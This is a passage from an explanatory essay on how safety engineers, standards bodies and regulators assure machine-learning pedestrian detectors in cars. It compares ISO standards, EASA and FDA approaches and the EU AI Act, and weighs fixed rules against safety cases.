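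Monitors too unreliable to control the brake can still record possible errors. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking smaller claims that support the main safety claim, for example that the car always stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or the safety case. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time instead of causing an emergency stop. A car could also record each time its lidar detects a person-sized object that the camera's detector missed, which would reveal many misses that now go unrecorded.

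## What engineers report, and what standards and regulators accept

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm and defend that choice to an assessor. Engineers who build systems with such monitors say they often have little basis for the choice, and that the standards their companies follow seldom help.

### Saying what the data should contain

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning. Eight came from five companies, including a carmaker and a developer of automated driving, and two were academics. Six said they had no requirements for how varied the training data should be, or no way to tell when it was complete. One pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind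 of road. One team had to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Four interviewees said they had no guidelines for choosing data, and some teams chose it by unwritten habits.

For test data, the 3/*n* rule gives part of the answer, because the number of night encounters engineers need doesn't depend on how rarely people drive at night. There is no such formula for training data, so engineers have to train a network on some night images and look at the results to find out how many it needs.

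Four interviewees could see only what went into the network and what came out, so they could not analyse how it might fail. One of them blamed the supplier, who did not want to reveal the details. A carmaker could get those details by making access to the network a condition of purchase, but its engineers would still have to make sense of millions of trained parameters.

### Requirements that fall behind the model

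Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, mostly from the Swedish car industry. They use "requirements debt" to mean outdated, vague or missing requirements that someone will have to fix later. For example, if a team extends its pedestrian detector to predict where people will walk, but nobody writes down how far ahead and how accurately it must predict, no test will check the new function against a requirement.

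Two interviewees judged performance by different rules. A machine-learning engineer from Cruise said that if an update makes something worse, a more important improvement elsewhere must justify it. A solution architect from Volvo described calculating accuracy in every scenario and taking the worst. A company could release a detector that misses more people at night but far fewer by day under the Cruise engineer's rule, but not under the Volvo architect's if night was already the worst scenario. An assessor needs to know which rule a company follows and, if it is the Cruise engineer's, who decides what counts as more important.

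The interviews are better evidence that requirements change quickly than that companies fail to keep up. Many of the quotations describe new sensors, features or tests, and Saeeda and Abraham infer from these that documents and checks lag behind. They also don't report how many interviewees described each problem.

### Choosing monitors and using models

Half of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and were unsure how a network's confidence score related to whether its output was correct. One said that requiring a second check on each detection lowered the share of real objects the system found. Another objected that responsibility for safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when both should contribute to it.

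Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Seventy percent had encountered problems in systems already in use. Respondents found alarm thresholds hard to set and grew tired of frequent alerts. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked their systems by hand. However, the survey covered machine learning in general. Education was the field respondents mentioned most often, and just over half had worked with machine learning for three years or less. These difficulties are probably at least as great in cars, where a false alarm can cause an emergency stop.

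There is less evidence on modelling tools, and some of it is old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from spring 2019, mainly from the space, aviation and military sectors. Respondents described 58 autonomous components, of which developers had built 38 percent with model-based tools and only 12 percent with machine learning. For 31 of the components, developers had specified requirements in the same way as for ordinary software. These figures provide little evidence about learned detectors today, but they suggest that a company adding a learned component may have no detailed system model to add it to, even in fields where failures can be catastrophic. In a more recent survey of 29 modelling practitioners by Li and colleagues, most used the first version of SysML, and only about half had any experience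 with the second, which the newer work on uncertainty depends on.

Companies with no safety risk report some of the same problems. *Engineering AI Systems* (Bosch, Olsson and Crnkovic, 2020) covers 16 cases, including property valuation and weather forecasting. Teams could not trace how their data depended on other data, and they struggled to specify the outcome they wanted. These problems therefore seem to come more from machine learning itself than from safety rules.

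### How much the interviews and surveys can establish

Ten interviews are enough to discover a common problem but too few to estimate how common it is. If 30 percent of engineers have a certain problem, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen engineers has it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But when six out of ten report a problem, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true frequency runs from 26 to 88 percent. The actual uncertainty is greater, because this interval assumes random selection, and Heyn and colleagues relied on contacts at the companies to suggest whom to interview.

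Engineers may also say that no method exists when they haven't heard of it, or keep quiet about duties their company neglects. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a survey of 185 people in the EU, did not explicitly mention legal obligations in its questions because compliance is a sensitive subject. None of these studies was designed to measure whether teams with better requirements build detectors that miss fewer pedestrians.

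In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) counted publications, which avoids relying on self-report. They suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were checking its safety. Of 140 papers from 2015 to 2020, 38 were about using machine learning in such systems, 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 used it as a tool for analysing safety, with some papers in two groups. The team found the expected gap only when they searched two transport conferences, one of which, on intelligent vehicles, had no papers on the safety of learned components.

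This is weak evidence that car researchers neglect safety. The team searched the transport conferences for machine-learning terms alone, which brought in many more papers on using the technology. Researchers who assess learned driving functions may also prefer safety conferences, where several of the papers listed in the review appeared.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. For the most dangerous hazards, engineers aim for less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. Software has no equivalent target. One of Heyn and colleagues' ten interviewees complained that for software the standard is entirely about process, and five found that their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance on machine learning.

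ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality. A detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun is a typical case. Engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They must then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable too. There is no universal limit, so the company chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and works out how much testing would show that the system meets it.

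Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next encounter will reveal a new kind of problem. If testers record *n* encounters and find *f* kinds of problem that occurred exactly once, this chance is about *f*/*n*. With 12 such kinds in 60,000 encounters, it is about one in 5,000. The estimate assumes that the test encounters resemble real ones and that testers notice every problem. It does not measure how dangerous the next new problem will be.

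ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify and check its data, analyse its errors and assemble the results into a safety argument. Werling and colleagues write that attention moves from the implementation to the data and tools.

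They also criticise it for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while the driver looks elsewhere. A supplier could therefore follow the document and show that its detector misses fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians, without anyone having shown that 1 percent is low enough. SMIRK's developers were in a similar position when they took their accuracy target from a worked example.

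### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for some machine-learning applications, with objectives for developers and ways to meet them. The guidance in effect turns the V-model into a W by adding a second V between design and final testing. In this second V, engineers set requirements for the data, collect it, train the network and verify the result. They then verify the network again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, its first step towards making the guidance part of aviation regulation. It planned to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation in a later proposal.

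SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant for building and certifying aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning, starting with models that do not keep learning in service.

Such a document would need to fill gaps in the existing standards. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, cite an analysis that found problems with tracing requirements and a lack of methods for verifying datasets. They also note that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development. Unlike the older software rules, the new aviation rules are therefore based on little operating experience.

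### Medical devices

US regulators have gone furthest in dealing with updates. The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Any other significant change still needs one.

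The maker of a device proposes the tests and pass marks, and FDA reviewers decide whether they are good enough for that device, rather than applying one accuracy limit to all devices. This improves on ordinary practice because the maker has to commit to the tests and pass marks before it sees the results.

### General standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries, so it offers guidance and contains no binding requirements. Engineers first classify how a system uses AI. A detector that triggers a brake automatically belongs at the most demanding level. They then place the technology in one of three classes:

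- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that are.
- Class III: no known methods are enough.

The pedestrian detector is clearly not in Class I. It belongs in Class II if today's tests, monitors and data checks are enough, and in Class III if they are not, but people disagree about whether they are enough. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn the guidance into requirements.

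Under the EU AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout the system's life. They must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Their data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements.

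These duties apply to cars only indirectly. As Stroeve and colleagues explain, the Act amends the laws on vehicles and aviation so that its requirements for high-risk systems are taken into account there. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. For the pedestrian detector, the date when the EU writes the requirements into its vehicle rules matters more than either of these.

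### The pedestrian detector under two regimes

An assessor who used the two road standards might ask the manufacturer for the following.

| Request | What she can measure | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the conditions in which the brake should work | Whether the tests include each condition | Whether something important is missing from the list, such as work clothing |
| A limit on missed pedestrians | Whether the detector stays within it | Whether the limit is low enough |
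| Evidence about the images | How many show night scenes, and how many labels in a sample are wrong | Whether they represent the roads where people will drive |
| A search for unknown hazards | How far the test cars drove, and how often new problems appeared | When the search can stop |
| A plan for monitoring cars after sale | How quickly the company investigates an alarm | Which alarms justify a recall |

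Every row includes a judgement, but some judgements are harder than others. She can compare a limit on missed pedestrians with the number of people human drivers hit, but she can compare a list of conditions only with other people's lists.

If a road regulator used the FDA's method for updates, the manufacturer might ask for permission to retrain the detector on more images of people in dark clothing, but not to change the camera. It would promise to test each new version on separate groups of encounters, such as children at night, and to release it only if the miss rate in each group had risen by no more than an agreed margin.

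The smaller that margin is, the more testing the company has to do. Suppose the old and new versions both miss 1 percent of pedestrians in a group, and the company tests each version on 2,000 encounters. Even if the two results are equal, the company cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the new version's miss rate is half a percentage point higher, which would mean 50 percent more missed pedestrians. To rule out a difference of a tenth of a point, it would need to test each version on about 54,000 encounters per group.

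The company can save a lot of this work by running both versions on the same recordings. If four-fifths of their misses are the same, about 11,000 encounters are enough. With that number, a new version exactly as good as the old one has only an even chance of passing, so the company would want more encounters. The assessor has to decide whether a tenth of a point is acceptable and whether the groups are the right ones, but can do so before the company has an update to defend.

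She would also have to ask which other parts of the car use the detector's output. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because an update to one part of the software disrupted another. Testing only the updated part might not have revealed the problem.

### Fixed rules or safety arguments

Regulators can require a fixed list of activities and check that developers have completed each one, or they can ask for a safety case and judge whether its argument holds for that system. Most regimes combine the two, but people disagree about how much of each suits learned components.

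A fixed list of required tests treats all companies alike. A small supplier knows in advance what it has to do, and an assessor can see that a test is missing without knowing the detector as well as its developers do. Persuasive engineers also find it harder to argue their way past a required test than past an open question.

A known weakness of safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion they want. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. SMIRK's safety case, which overlooked the problem with the road worker, is a much milder example.

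Fixed rules work best when they record what engineers have learned from long experience. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations. They note that engineers and regulators developed the existing standards carefully, step by step and by consensus, and they want rules for machine learning to develop in the same way, from the practice of people who work with it. Even after excluding systems that keep learning in service, they found seven main challenges to certification, including how to specify what a model should do and how to show that its data is representative.

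Following a process also guarantees less for a network than for written code. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same network. All 50 would have passed a checklist for the training process, but some performed much worse than others on pixelated photographs. Stroeve and colleagues similarly criticise aviation's assurance levels, which set stricter development requirements where failures would be more serious, because meeting those requirements does not show whether a particular system performs safely enough.

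In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British engineering institution, expects developers to use "alternative safety arguments" for now, because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in conventional safety standards. UK authorities normally accept conformity with standards for established technologies, but a developer can argue from first principles where no standard exists. The IET also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

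Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases don't suit AI either. These cases depend on clear specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. But developers discover what an AI system can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. The paper proposes templates for safety cases that developers update with each new test result. Its argument is mainly about generative AI and applies only partly to the pedestrian detector. A carmaker can keep the detector unchanged between releases, and nobody can give it new tasks by typing instructions. But the carmaker does discover the detector's weaknesses after training, so it should update the safety case when it finds one.

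Regulators would do best to standardise the parts that nobody has a good reason to vary. A separate team should collect the test data, the company should publish results for each group of pedestrians as well as the average, and the tests should cover the version of the system that runs on the car's chip. The acceptable miss rate and the list of conditions need to be justified case by case, because they depend on the car, the roads and the people who use them.

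Fixed tests can also go out of date or multiply. An engineering manager at the car supplier Aptiv told Saeeda and Abraham that the only tests used to be those of Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, but that individual countries were now adapting such tests. At least some of the scenarios should be kept secret from the developers, as with any validation data.

Safety arguments need assessors who can challenge them. An assessor who can't tell whether 11,000 encounters are enough will tend to accept whatever number the manufacturer proposes. A regulator with few such assessors will probably protect pedestrians better with a short list of demanding tests than with a long safety case that nobody on its staff can question.
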